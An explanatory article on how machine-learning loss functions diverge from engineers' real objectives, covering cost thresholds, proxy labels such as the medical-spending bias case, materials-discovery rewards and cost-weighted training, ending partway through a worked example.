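# When a model's loss function differs from the engineer's real objective in applied machine learning

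## What a learning system minimises and what an engineer wants

Supervised learning builds a program from examples instead of hand-written rules. Each example pairs an input, such as a chest X-ray or the recipe of an alloy, with a known answer, called a label, such as the diagnosis or the measured strength. A model is a formula that uses adjustable numbers, called parameters, to turn an input into a prediction. Training adjusts the parameters until the predictions are close to the labels, in the hope that predictions for unlabelled inputs will also be close to the correct answers.

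The loss function defines "close" by assigning a number to each prediction error, and the training procedure makes the average of those numbers small. A common choice is squared error, which is the square of the difference between the prediction and the label. The EPFL course page *Supervised learning as loss minimization* gives a three-point example with inputs 0, 2 and 2 and labels −1, 4 and 3. The example is abstract, so we can treat the input as the grams of an additive in a batch of plastic and the label as the change in the plastic's strength.

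The model is a straight line with two parameters, its height at zero and its slope. The line 2x predicts 0, 4 and 4, missing by 1, 0 and 1, so its average squared error is about 0.67. The line −1 + 2.25x predicts −1, 3.5 and 3.5, missing by 0, 0.5 and 0.5, so its average squared error is about 0.17. Training produces this second line because no line does better, since two batches with the same amount of additive came out differently and a line can return only one number for both.

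The company already knows the strength of those three batches. It cares about the next one, and the quantity that matters there is the expected prediction error, the average loss over the cases the model will meet:

R(f) = E[ ℓ( f(X), Y ) ]

Here f is the model, X and Y are the input and label of a case drawn at random from the population the model will serve, ℓ is the loss function, and E stands for the average over all such cases. Statisticians also call this quantity the risk. Nobody observes the whole population, so engineers estimate the risk by averaging the loss over examples they kept out of training. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025), this estimate is justified if the held-out examples are independent of the model, are drawn independently from the same distribution, and are plentiful. Researchers typically mean a small average loss on test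 data when they say "good performance", as Holland and Tanabe (2023) note in *A Survey of Learning Criteria Going Beyond the Usual Risk*.

The plastics company wants a plastic that earns more than it cost to develop, and predicting strength is only one part of achieving that.

### From the training loss to the project objective

People use the word "objective" for at least four things in a project like this: the training loss, the evaluation metric, the decision rule and the project objective. Each can fail to match the next. The training loss determines which model comes out of training, the evaluation metric determines which of several models the engineers keep, and the decision rule determines how predictions are used. The project objective is the value of what happens as a result, minus all the costs of achieving it.

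Engineers choose the training loss partly for convenience. Most training procedures adjust the parameters in small steps, so they need a loss that changes smoothly with them. Real costs are often not smooth. The value of a batch may drop from full price to nothing if it falls just short of a customer's specification.

The evaluation metric is the score people look at to decide whether a model is useful, according to *M12*, a Dalhousie University course module. It can differ from the training loss. A team may train a classifier on log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true answer, and then compare classifiers by the share of answers they get right. A metric can also give errors the wrong weight. In his blog post *Choice of Metrics*, the machine-learning researcher John Langford describes a prediction contest scored by log loss, in which one good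 entry would have won without a single example that it got wrong with very high confidence. For example, a model that gives the truth a probability of 0.0001 incurs a log loss of about 9.2, as much as some 87 predictions that give the truth a probability of 0.9. Langford thinks this scoring was unfair to the entry, because log loss has no upper bound and real-world losses usually do.

A prediction has an effect only when someone acts on it, so the outcome also depends on the rule that turns predictions into decisions. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) describes an engineer who builds a system to give advice on chest X-rays. The model returns a probability of pneumonia, and a separate step turns the probability into advice. Suppose that missing a case is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm. Raising the alarm then does less expected harm whenever 99p is greater than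 1 − p, that is, for every patient whose probability p is above 1%. If the engineer leaves the threshold at 50%, the system will send home patients with a 40% chance of pneumonia. Lowering the threshold to 1% would fix this dangerous error without changing the model or its expected prediction error.

The last link is between actions and the value of their results. Hall (2016), in *The preoccupation with test error in applied machine learning*, calls test error "just a proxy" for what a business usually cares about, which is whether the model makes money. Hall's example of better practice is recommendation systems, where companies had for years tested whether a new model led to more purchases than the one already in use. In materials science, this link can also fail for physical reasons. *Lessons from the trenches on evaluating machine-learning systems in materials science* (2025) uses the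 term "phantom progress" for better scores without better results, and warns that a model with excellent scores may propose materials that are theoretically superb but impossible in practice.

### Two kinds of gap

These examples show two faults that need different remedies. The loss either weights errors wrongly or omits a harmful consequence entirely.

The plastic example shows how the wrong loss function can do harm. Suppose the company makes ten batches with 2 grams of additive. Nine gain 3 units of strength and one, for unknown reasons, gains 13. Langford (2007), in *Loss Function Semantics*, explains that squared error leads a model to predict the mean of the possible outcomes, while absolute error (the plain size of the miss) leads it to predict the median. So a model trained with squared error predicts a gain of 4 for the next batch, and one trained with absolute error predicts 3.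 If the company blends all its batches and their strengths average out, 4 is the useful number. If it sells each batch separately to customers who refuse any gain below 3.5, nine batches in ten are waste, and a prediction of 4 would lead the company to make them anyway. The model trained with squared error minimises its loss correctly in both cases, but its prediction is only useful when the company needs the average.

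An engineer who notices that the loss gives an error the wrong weight can correct for it. One remedy is to change the loss so that training takes account of how serious each kind of error is. Another is to leave the loss alone and account for seriousness afterwards, through the decision rule. In the chest X-ray experiments of Autor and colleagues, the second approach generally did as well as the first or better.

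A missing cost is out of reach of any loss function. Write θ for the model's parameters, R(θ) for its expected prediction error, and C for the money spent on labels, on the laboratory tests behind them and on the engineers' wages. Suppose the engineer, wishing to be honest about costs, adds the bill to the loss and tells the computer to minimise

R(θ) + C

Adding C to the loss does not change the parameters that training returns. C is the same for every value of θ, so it raises the whole loss curve by a constant and leaves the lowest point at the same θ. Training follows derivatives, and the derivative of C with respect to θ is zero. Measuring C more accurately would not change the result.

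Some laboratory costs do depend on the model's parameters, and these belong with the errors that the loss prices wrongly. If the company tests every recipe the model recommends, each bad recommendation wastes a test. The cost of that test is the cost of a false positive, and an engineer can include it in the loss or the decision rule. The cost of the tests that produced the training data doesn't depend on the parameters, because the company paid for those tests before training began.

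Suppose the company spends $300,000 on strength tests and wages and trains two models on the resulting data. In the factory, the model with the lower expected prediction error saves $200,000 in wasted plastic, and the other saves $120,000. The loss function ranks the models correctly, but the project loses $100,000 with the better one and would lose $180,000 with the worse one. If the same data had cost $30,000, the project would have made a profit with either model, though their prediction losses would have been exactly the same. A loss function that weights errors by their financial cost can therefore be used to rank models trained on the same data, but not to decide whether the project is worth funding.

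Even the ranking fails once the models come from different data. If the company buys twice as many labels and gets a third model with slightly lower error, that model ranks first by loss, whatever the extra labels cost. Once the $300,000 is spent, the company should still use the better model, since saving $200,000 is better than saving nothing. A low loss is therefore a fair guide to what to do with an existing model, but little help to a manager deciding a year earlier whether to start the project.

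### Failures of another sort

A model with the right loss can still fail because it overfits or because conditions change after deployment. A model overfits when its parameters capture accidents of the training examples along with the underlying pattern, so its training loss is low but its expected prediction error is high. Engineers check for overfitting by testing on held-out examples, but Hall points out that a team that repeatedly adjusts its model and retests it on the same held-out set will eventually overfit that set too. After deployment, customers' tastes may shift, competitors may enter the market, or the supplier may alter the additive, and the average over old cases then no longer describes the new ones.

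With both problems, the expected prediction error on incoming cases is higher than the engineer believed. More data, a simpler model or retraining may fix this. But the gap between the loss and the project objective would remain even with unlimited data from exactly the right population and the best possible parameters.

It can be hard to tell why a deployed model performs poorly. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) cites the Epic Sepsis model, a widely used hospital warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model did well in internal validation but later missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising alerts for 18% of patients. Figures like these could arise because the patients differed from those used in validation, or because the validation score had little to do with timely treatment. The two explanations call for different repairs, and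 the figures alone are not enough to distinguish them.

Researchers in the wider field of AI alignment study how to make AI systems do what people intend, and they ask a similar question about systems that act far more freely than a classifier. Autor and colleagues define two forms of alignment for the simpler case. External alignment holds when the model produced by the loss function, combined with a decision rule, gives the human the highest expected utility. Internal alignment holds when training with a loss function yields the model that performs best on it.

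### How loss came apart from money

The word "loss" originally meant something close to the project objective. *Loss* (Campolo, 2025), a history of the idea, traces its statistical sense to the mathematician Abraham Wald, who wrote in 1939 that in industrial production one can often express the importance of an error "in terms of money". Machine learning later used loss in two ways that don't require anyone to know how important an error is. By the 1980s researchers were using the measured error as a signal for adjusting a network's parameters. In 1998 the theorist Vladimir Vapnik used loss functions to distinguish kinds of task. Regression (predicting a quantity) had squared loss, while pattern recognition had a loss of 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one.

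A reader of Langford's post *Loss Function Semantics* objected that the loss should be defined first, as the negative of the user's utility, and the method chosen to suit it. In *Choice of Metrics*, Langford agreed that the best way to judge success is by "the loss imposed on you by the world", but gave three reasons why engineers often cannot use it. The prediction may feed into a complicated process that gives no feedback on its effect. Another system may need the prediction to have a fixed meaning, such as a probability, whatever the final purpose. Or the correct loss may be unknown, and perhaps discoverable only by experiment. The plastics company could face all three problems at once if its strength forecasts went to a planning department that combined them with sales forecasts for a product not yet on sale. For such cases, Langford advises choosing a substitute carefully, above all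 by asking how well it reflects the real problem.

In *Machine Learning that Matters*, Wagstaff (2012) thought that researchers had largely stopped asking whether their results mattered outside machine learning. Of 152 papers from the 2011 International Conference on Machine Learning, 148 reported experiments, and 34 of those used only artificial data and standard datasets from a public archive at the University of California, Irvine. Only one interpreted its results in the context of the field the data came from. Wagstaff observed that researchers had competed for years to build the best classifier of irises or mushrooms, with no visible effect on botany or mycology. An accuracy of 80% might be enough for irises, but someone deciding whether to eat a mushroom might want 99% or more, and averaging accuracy over both datasets hides this difference. Wagstaff also blamed journals and conferences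 for rewarding researchers who chose algorithms and ran experiments, while giving little credit for collecting the data beforehand or persuading anyone to use the results.

The count covers what researchers reported at one conference and does not show that their methods were useless. Wagstaff credits machine learning with effectively solving spam filtering. Benchmarks have since had a bigger success with the protein-structure models of John Jumper and Demis Hassabis, which Freiesleben and Zezulka cite. The models far outperformed earlier methods in a long-running prediction contest and earned the two a Nobel Prize in 2024. Unlike the iris data, the contest scored something biologists already wanted to know, the shape of a protein. Where benchmarks score something less useful, the complaint has persisted. *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026) says the field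 still judges work by benchmark numbers, and Mondal and Bhardwaj collected 28 cases, from classrooms to law offices, in which good scores did not match real usefulness. These cases prove that the gap occurs in practice, but how often it occurs is harder to establish because nobody compiles the projects in which the score and the result agreed.

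## Stating the objective and choosing what to predict

Nobody can measure the gap between a loss function and a project objective until somebody has written the objective down. For a project that spends money to find or make something, it is a sum with six terms:

project objective = value of good outcomes − harm from errors − tests − data − building − running

| Term | What belongs in it | Who can usually supply the figure |
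|---|---|---|
| Value of good outcomes | The number of successes times the worth of each | Whoever sells or uses the result, such as the sales department, or clinicians and patients |
| Harm from errors | Damage beyond the price of a wasted test, such as a product recall or a patient sent home ill | Quality and safety staff; in medicine, clinicians |
| Tests | Checking the candidates that the model recommends | The laboratory manager |
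| Data | Training labels, the laboratory work behind them, licences, cleaning | The laboratory manager, or the supplier of the data |
| Building | Wages of engineers and advising experts, computing for training | The project manager |
| Running | Computing for each prediction, monitoring, retraining, staff who act on the predictions | The operations or IT department |

The last four terms can mostly be looked up. A laboratory knows what a test costs, and a supplier will quote a price for data. The value of a good outcome and the harm of an error have to be forecast, and the engineer who trains the model is seldom the best person to do it. A rough guess from the sales department is still better than leaving a term out, which amounts to guessing that it is zero.

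An objective can easily count the same thing twice. When the model misses a good material, the value of good outcomes is already lower, so the objective should not also count the miss as harm. It should also count the cost of a test only once, even if the result later goes into the training data.

Engineers also have to measure harm against what the project would do without the model. A model that misses a case of pneumonia harms the patient if a radiologist would otherwise have read the X-ray, but leaves the patient no worse off if nobody would have read it.

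### An invented laboratory

Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 candidate materials, of which 100 (1%) are good. A test costs $1,000 and settles whether a candidate is good. A good material is worth $20,000, and the laboratory can afford 200 tests. A wrong recommendation wastes a test but does no other harm, so it adds nothing beyond the cost of testing. We ignore the fixed costs of data and of building and running the model for now.

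If a share h of the tested candidates proves good, the profit from n tests is

n × ($20,000 × h − $1,000)

The bracket is zero when h = 1,000 / 20,000, so the break-even hit rate is 5%, or ten good materials in 200 tests. Testing at random gives a hit rate of about 1%. On average, the laboratory would spend $200,000 to find two good materials worth $40,000 in total, and so lose $160,000. The chance that 200 random picks would include the ten or more good materials needed to break even is below one in 10,000.

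Testing nothing earns $0, which is better than testing at random, so a model has to earn more than $0 to be worth using. Each additional good material among the 200 picks adds $20,000, so two models can be compared by how many good materials they pick. The most the laboratory could earn is $1.9 million, by testing only the 100 good materials.

In *Machine-learned metrics for predicting the likelihood of success in materials discovery*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2019) do the same arithmetic by counting tests. If a share p of the candidates is good, random search needs 1/p tests on average to find one. Here that is 100 tests, or $100,000 for a material worth $20,000. They also simulated searches through two databases with known answers. A model chose one candidate at a time, and they retrained it after each result. The model nearly always needed fewer tests than random search, but the number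 of tests depended strongly on the share of good candidates and less on the model's quality.

A real laboratory is unlikely to know at the start what share of its candidates are good. If 5% were good, testing at random would break even. If only 0.1% were good, the whole collection would contain ten good materials, and a model would have to include all ten in its 200 picks just to break even. Kim and colleagues propose estimating the quality of a collection from a model's predictions before testing begins. A laboratory can also look up its hit rate in past searches.

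### Proxy targets

The laboratory wants to predict which materials are good, but it may have tested too few to train a model on. It may well have plenty of other data, such as a computed stability for every candidate. If it trains the model on computed stability, that becomes a proxy target, a recorded quantity that the model learns to predict in place of the one the engineer cares about.

A model that predicts the wrong proxy perfectly can still lose money. Suppose that 2,500 of the 10,000 candidates are stable according to the computation, and that these include all 100 good materials. The laboratory receives 200 stable candidates chosen by a model that predicts computed stability without error. About 4% of them are good, so the laboratory finds about eight, worth $160,000, and loses $40,000. The engineers can't prevent this by making the model more accurate, because its prediction error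 is already zero.

Proxies are tempting because they are plentiful. *Lessons from the trenches on evaluating machine-learning systems in materials science* describes the McNamara fallacy of measuring what is easy to measure and treating everything else as if it did not exist. For example, researchers sometimes judge models by how well they predict a crystal's formation energy, the energy change when the crystal forms from its elements, and ignore whether anyone can make the crystal.

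The same review discusses the band gap, the energy an electron needs before it can carry current. The usual calculations give values systematically below laboratory measurements. A model trained on calculated gaps learns the underestimate and will look accurate on test data that contains the same underestimate.

This kind of error may be harmless. If the calculation were 30% too low for every material, the ranking would still be correct, and multiplying by a constant would correct the values. A proxy does more damage when its error differs between groups of cases that the project has to rank against each other.

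### Medical spending as a proxy for need

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra appointments and dedicated nurses. The programmes are expensive, so the health systems use commercial software to decide which patients to offer a place. By industry estimates, such tools are applied to about 200 million people a year.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one widely used tool at a large academic hospital. The data included the tool's scores for primary care patients from 2013 to 2015, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of the score and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

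The programme was meant for the patients who would benefit most. Benefit is hard to observe because nobody sees how the same patient would have fared both with and without the programme. Health systems therefore assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most, and the software's developers used the next year's medical spending to represent need. Spending was a reasonable choice because insurance records contain it, sick people cost more on average, and part of the programme's purpose was to save money. The software did not use race as an input.

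Outsiders rarely see inside commercial software, but these researchers had its inputs, its predictions and the patients' later records, so they could compare the scores with both spending and health. The scores were about right for spending. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 a year and White patients $34,059. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker.

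The reason was that Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest possible causes including transport, the demands of work and childcare, mistrust of doctors and discrimination. Whatever the cause, a model that predicts spending accurately will reproduce the difference. The bias would have remained even with a lower prediction error, and measuring that error would not have revealed it.

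To see how this affected who was offered help, the researchers ran a simulation in which they replaced White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used the conditions that patients turned out to have, which are not available when a model makes its predictions, so it is a better guide to the size of the problem than to what a new model would achieve.

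A second experiment is more useful for that. The researchers trained three models the same way on different labels and looked at the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Training label | Share of all costs in this group | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in this group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
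| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own label, but the differences were only a few percentage points. An engineer could have defended any of the three. But the share of Black patients in the group that would be offered help was nearly twice as high with one label as with another.

Doctors made the final enrolment decisions, but they corrected only a little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions would have given 26.9%.

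The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data for 3.7 million patients. By its count, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a version that kept the inputs and training process but replaced the label with an index combining health and cost. This change reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

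This result concerns who gets a high score, not whether patients became healthier. The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy for need, though a much closer one than spending. It counts a mild illness the same as a severe one, and patients who rarely see a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses.

### What happened after the study

Within days, New York's regulators called on UnitedHealth Group, whose Optum business made the software, to stop using it or show that there was no problem, according to Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019). The company defended its product. Fox 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm* identifies the software as Impact Pro and quotes the regulators' letter, which called the discriminatory results "unlawful in New York" whether or not anyone intended them.

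NIHCM's *Research Insights* reports that the researchers offered free help removing bias from other health algorithms. A competitor, Milliman (2020), tested its own risk models with similar measures. Its models do not use past costs as an input, because poor care can lead to overtreatment, which raises a patient's costs even though the patient is no sicker.

That design choice has some support from later research. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show that extra inputs can make a model worse when its target is a proxy. Write ŷ for the prediction without the extra input, d for the amount by which the input moves it, and Y for the patient's true need. Adding the input changes the expected squared error, measured against true need, by

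E[d²] − 2 E[ d × (Y − ŷ) ]

Because E[d²] is never negative, the extra input reduces the error only if it moves predictions towards true need by enough to outweigh E[d²]. For example, two patients may be equally ill even though one had more spent on their care last year. Past spending correctly raises that patient's predicted future spending, but the patient may need no more help than the other. If the proxy differed from true need only by random noise, extra inputs would generally help.

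Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested this on a synthetic version of the hospital data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. They trained two models to predict spending. One used 150 inputs, and the other used 128, omitting past spending and demographic details. At every programme size, the smaller model selected more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and more Black patients. Because the data were synthetic, the size of the improvement could be different in a real hospital.

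The surest way to check a proxy is to get the true label for some of the cases. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend this even if the sample is too small to train on, since it may still be large enough to compare models. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* reports that 1,024 patient records, 3% of those available, were enough for its method to choose among the three labels in the table.

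The check also has to compare the real objective between groups with the same score. According to *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, spending would have passed a conventional validity test as a label because it reliably measures how much care people use. The fault appeared only when researchers held the score fixed and compared need between groups. The invented laboratory could do the same by testing oxides and sulphides with equal computed stability. If the oxides prove good far more often, following the model will waste tests on sulphides.

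A target closer to the real goal can introduce its own distortion. *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* (Coots, Linn and colleagues, 2024) discusses lung cancer models that predict how many years of life a patient would gain from screening. This seems a better target than cancer risk because the purpose of screening is to extend life. But Black Americans have a lower average life expectancy, which researchers attribute to social conditions such as income. The model may therefore predict a smaller gain for a Black patient partly because of those conditions.

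### Experts and a written score

The proxy in the hospital case came from existing records, but materials scientists often write the target themselves as a formula. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (Okabe, Kishida and colleagues, 2026) measured how much one such formula differs from experts' judgement.

The formula scores bands by how flat they are. A band diagram plots the energies that electrons in a crystal can have against their momentum. Where a band is nearly flat, interactions between electrons matter more, which can lead to magnetism or unusual superconductivity. A band counts only if it stays within 0.2 electronvolts of the Fermi level, roughly the energy up to which electrons fill the bands, along at least half of the plotted path. A band that is perfectly flat along 40% of the path and then leaves this window is therefore excluded. For a band that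 counts, the score is the range of energies it covers along the stretch inside the window (smaller is better).

Ten researchers judged the same 200 pairs of band diagrams, choosing the better one in each pair or declaring a tie. In 193 pairs, the majority and the score each favoured one crystal, and they favoured the same one in 83% of those pairs.

The other 17% could have been random mistakes. If two experts each disagree with the score at random in 20% of pairs, they should disagree with each other in 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of pairs. If they disagree with the score for a common reason, they will disagree with each other less often. Of the 45 possible pairings of the ten experts, 44 showed less disagreement than independent mistakes would produce.

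This is weaker evidence than it looks. Some diagrams are hard for everyone, so experts can make mistakes on the same pairs without sharing a criterion. When Okabe and colleagues simulated such experts, the count reached 44 of 45 in 4% to 9% of the simulations. The size of the effect is better evidence. Real experts disagreed with each other 7.5 percentage points less than they would have if their mistakes were independent, compared with 3.6 points less in the simulations. None of the 400 simulations reached 7.5 points.

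So the experts probably did share a criterion that the score lacks. Some of it may have come from their instructions. In a larger set of comparisons, which the team used for training, the instructions asked for a wide flat region, "ideally isolated from other bands", and the score doesn't measure isolation.

The team then fitted a function to the experts' choices in this training set. It gives each crystal a number r, called a latent reward, and the probability that an expert prefers crystal a to crystal b is

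σ( r(a) − r(b) )

Here σ is a function that turns a difference of zero into 50% and a large positive difference into nearly 100%. This reward gave high ranks to some crystals that a search by score would have discarded. Two of them, KCo₂As₂ and CoGa, have partly flat bands and already appear in the experimental literature.

The team also used the reward to steer a program that generates new crystals. One of the authors, judging pairs without knowing which crystals came from the steered program, preferred the steered program's crystals in 65% of the pairs where he or she made a choice. Counting ties as half a win lowers the figure to about 60%. When the reward was instead fitted to all the votes, including those without quality control, the steered program's crystals won only 55% of the time, which is too close to half to rule out chance.

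A second part of the study replaced experts with laboratory records, to predict whether anyone can make a given crystal. Each pair contained one crystal that laboratories had reported making and one that existed only as a computation. On 2,989 pairs with chemical compositions that were new to the model, the learned reward ranked the synthesised crystal higher 87% of the time, compared with 74% for computed stability. The advantage disappeared in 690 pairs where both crystals had the same composition. The reward was right in 67% of those pairs and computed stability in 70%, a difference that could be due to chance.

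Laboratory records, like medical spending, reflect only what people did, not what they could have done. A patient who never reached a doctor costs little, and a crystal that nobody has tried to make has no laboratory record. Okabe and colleagues acknowledge that some of their computed-only crystals may be synthesisable. An existing classifier, CSLLM, labelled 55% of the computed-only crystals in a sample of 360 pairs as synthesisable, and the records can't be used to tell how many of those labels were wrong.

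The study's three new flat-band candidates exist only as calculations, and the team names laboratory testing as the next step. Even if one of these crystals is synthesized, it might not be useful, because a flat band is only a sign that interesting physics may be present.

The study's third part, on heat conduction, is a good example of checking a proxy in advance. The team wanted crystals that conduct heat well, and used a vibration frequency as the target. It had both the frequency and a computed conductivity for 1,954 materials. Where two materials clearly differed in conductivity, the one with the higher frequency was the better conductor in 82% of pairs. The steered program then produced crystals with higher frequencies, and the team estimated that their median conductivity was 3.7 times as high. That estimate came from a statistical fit. The team did not compute or measure the conductivity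 of any generated crystal.

### Goals that nobody can price

One objection is that the six-term sum requires prices that do not exist. Nobody knows what a flat-band crystal is worth until someone finds a use for it. Coots and colleagues count psychological stress and time away from work among the costs of lung cancer screening, but stress has no market price.

But a decision implies how much its benefits are worth relative to its drawbacks, even if nobody states it. Coots and colleagues set the threshold for screening where the expected benefits equal the expected drawbacks, and they use a recommended threshold of 2% risk. Scanning everyone above 2% implies that the benefit of screening one person who has cancer is worth about 50 scans, including the worry and inconvenience they bring. Doctors can discuss whether that is reasonable without putting a dollar value on a life.

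If people can give only a rough price, a range may be enough. Suppose a good material in the invented laboratory is worth between $10,000 and $40,000. The break-even hit rate is then between 10% and 2.5%. Testing at random, with a hit rate of 1%, loses money at every price in the range, and testing the picks of a model with a hit rate of 15% makes money at every price, so the laboratory doesn't need a better estimate in either case. It does need one if the model's hit rate is 6%, because testing then makes money at $40,000 but loses money at $10,000. At that point, asking a likely customer what they would pay might be more useful than another month of work on the model.

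A constraint sets a limit on something instead of giving it a price. The laboratory's 200 tests are a constraint, and so is a rule against toxic ingredients. Limits are easy to state and check, but they can be expensive without anyone noticing. If the next candidate on the list has a 50% chance of being good, skipping a 201st test costs the laboratory $9,000 on average.

A limit on the wrong quantity can also hurt the people it is meant to protect. Coots and colleagues consider a rule that doctors must recommend lung cancer screening at equal rates in every racial group. In their data, 62% of White people, 74% of Black people, 36% of Hispanic people and 35% of Asian people are above the 2% risk threshold. To bring every group to 62%, the threshold would have to rise to about 2.6% for Black people and fall to 1.2% for Hispanic and Asian people. A Black patient with a risk of 2.3% would then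 lose a scan that was likely to be worthwhile, and an Asian patient with a risk of 1.5% would be offered a scan that was unlikely to be worthwhile.

Pairwise choices help when people can recognise what they want but cannot describe it. The flat-band experts only had to choose between two diagrams, without deciding how to weigh isolation against width. People also judge more reliably by comparing options than by scoring them.

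However, such choices don't show how much any crystal is worth, because adding 100 to every crystal's latent reward would leave the differences, and so the predicted choices, the same. The reward can therefore rank 10,000 candidates without showing whether even the best is worth a $1,000 test. The laboratory could ask its experts whether they would rather have a particular crystal or the money for ten more tests, but then it would again be asking them for a price.

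Pooling the choices of several people also assumes that they want the same thing. For quality control, Okabe and colleagues excluded one expert who agreed with the others less than 75% of the time. That is sensible if the expert was careless, but if the expert had noticed something the others missed, the learned reward will not reflect it.

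## Pricing the errors: during training or afterwards

Once a project has assigned a numerical value to each outcome, the engineers have to build those values into the system. *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models*, a paper on clinical radiology, notes that they can do this during development or at deployment. Cost-weighted training puts the values into the loss, and after-training adjustment puts them into the decision rule.

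Weighting errors during training and adjusting for them afterwards would lead to the same decisions if training were perfect. Real training is imperfect, so the choice affects what the model learns. The most direct comparisons favour adjusting afterwards, often by a small margin, but weighting does better in some situations.

### The cost threshold

Suppose a system can either act on a case, for example by raising an alarm, or leave it alone. Acting on a negative case costs c_FP (a false positive), and leaving a positive case alone costs c_FN (a false negative). Correct decisions cost nothing. If the case has probability p of being positive, then

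expected cost of acting = (1 − p) × c_FP

expected cost of not acting = p × c_FN

Acting is cheaper when p × c_FN is greater than (1 − p) × c_FP. Collecting the terms in p gives the cost threshold:

act when p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

If a false alarm has a cost of 1 and a missed case has a cost of 99, the rule gives the 1% threshold from the pneumonia example. For a patient with a 3% chance of pneumonia, the expected cost is 0.03 × 99 = 2.97 for sending them home and 0.97 × 1 = 0.97 for raising the alarm. The system should therefore raise the alarm, even though the patient is probably healthy.

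*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) credits Pauker and Kassirer with an early version of this reasoning in medicine, and Domingos and Elkan with establishing it in machine learning.

The invented laboratory's break-even hit rate of 5% is also its cost threshold. A wasted test costs $1,000, and a missed good material costs $19,000 (its value less the cost of the test it would have needed). The laboratory should use its 200 tests on the highest-scoring candidates, leaving out any that score below 5%.

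Only the ratio of the two costs matters, but companies do not always explain where their ratio comes from. The truck maker Scania published a dataset of truck faults with a cost of 10 for each false alarm and 500 for each missed fault, so a truck should be flagged when its probability of a fault is above about 2%. *Deep Learning with Dynamically Weighted Loss Function*, which uses the dataset, notes that nobody explains these figures. If a missed fault really cost 250, the threshold should be 3.8%, and every truck with a fault probability between 2% and 3.8% would be flagged wrongly.

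When there are more than two possible actions, a single threshold is not enough, so the system has to calculate the expected cost of each action and choose the one with the lowest. For example, suppose a radiologist can review a doubtful X-ray at a cost of 0.5 and is always right. Review then has the lowest expected cost for every patient whose probability of disease is between about 0.5% and 50%.

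### What a perfectly trained model reports

The cost threshold works only if p is a calibrated prediction, so that 3% of the patients who receive a score of 3% really have pneumonia. A proper loss encourages this. Write q for the true probability and p for the model's report. The average log loss is

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

If a model predicts probability p for an event whose true probability is q, the slope of its expected log loss with respect to p is zero when q / p = (1 − q) / (1 − p), which is true only if p = q. The model therefore gets the lowest average loss by predicting 3% for a patient whose true probability is 3%.

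Cost-weighted training multiplies the loss on positive cases by a weight w₁ and the loss on negative cases by a weight w₀. The lowest average loss is then at

p = w₁q / ( w₁q + w₀(1 − q) )

With weights of 99 and 1, the best report for the same patient is 2.97 / (2.97 + 0.97), or about 75%, where 2.97 is the expected cost of not acting and 0.97 is the expected cost of acting. The report therefore exceeds 50% exactly when acting has the lower expected cost, so a 50% cut-off on the report triggers the same alarms as a 1% cut-off on the true probability.

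| True probability | Report of a perfectly trained model with weights of 99 and 1 |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 33% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 3% | 75% |
| 10% | 92% |
| 50% | 99% |

For several classes, Autor and colleagues give the best weighted prediction for class y as

p(y) = w(y) q(y) / Σ w(k) q(k)

where the sum runs over all classes k. Dividing each prediction by its class weight, and rescaling the results so that they add up to one, recovers the true probabilities.

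A weighted score of 75% can badly mislead a doctor who reads it as a probability. Similarly, if one engineer trains with weights of 99 and 1 and a colleague then applies the 1% threshold, the system will raise the alarm for every patient with a true probability above about 0.01%, because the weights and the threshold each treat a missed case as 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

Class weights should reflect what errors cost, but when one class is rare, engineers often weight each class in inverse proportion to its frequency. In the invented laboratory, where 1% of the candidates are good, this gives good materials 99 times the weight of bad ones. A cut-off of 50% then selects every candidate whose true probability of being good is above 1%, and the laboratory loses money on those between 1% and 5%. The correct ratio, based on what good materials are worth, is 19 to 1.

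### Choosing and learning

Even if the two methods lead to the same action for every patient, it can matter which one an engineer uses, because the loss function does two jobs, according to Autor and colleagues. It determines what a model reports given what it has learned, which they call choosing, and it affects learning by steering the model's parameters during training. The formula for the weighted prediction shows that weights can make the choosing correct. But heavy weights can also weaken the reward for learning, which is how much the loss falls when the model learns to tell cases apart.

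Suppose a half-trained model gives every patient in a large group a probability of 50%. It then learns a pattern that splits the group into halves with true probabilities of 25% and 75%. With ordinary log loss, the average loss falls from 0.693 to 0.562. With weights of 1.98 and 0.02, which have the same ratio of 99 to 1 but average one, it falls only from 0.056 to 0.051, a reduction about 24 times smaller. The probabilities that minimize the weighted loss also change little, from 99% for everyone to 97% for one half and 99.7% for the other.

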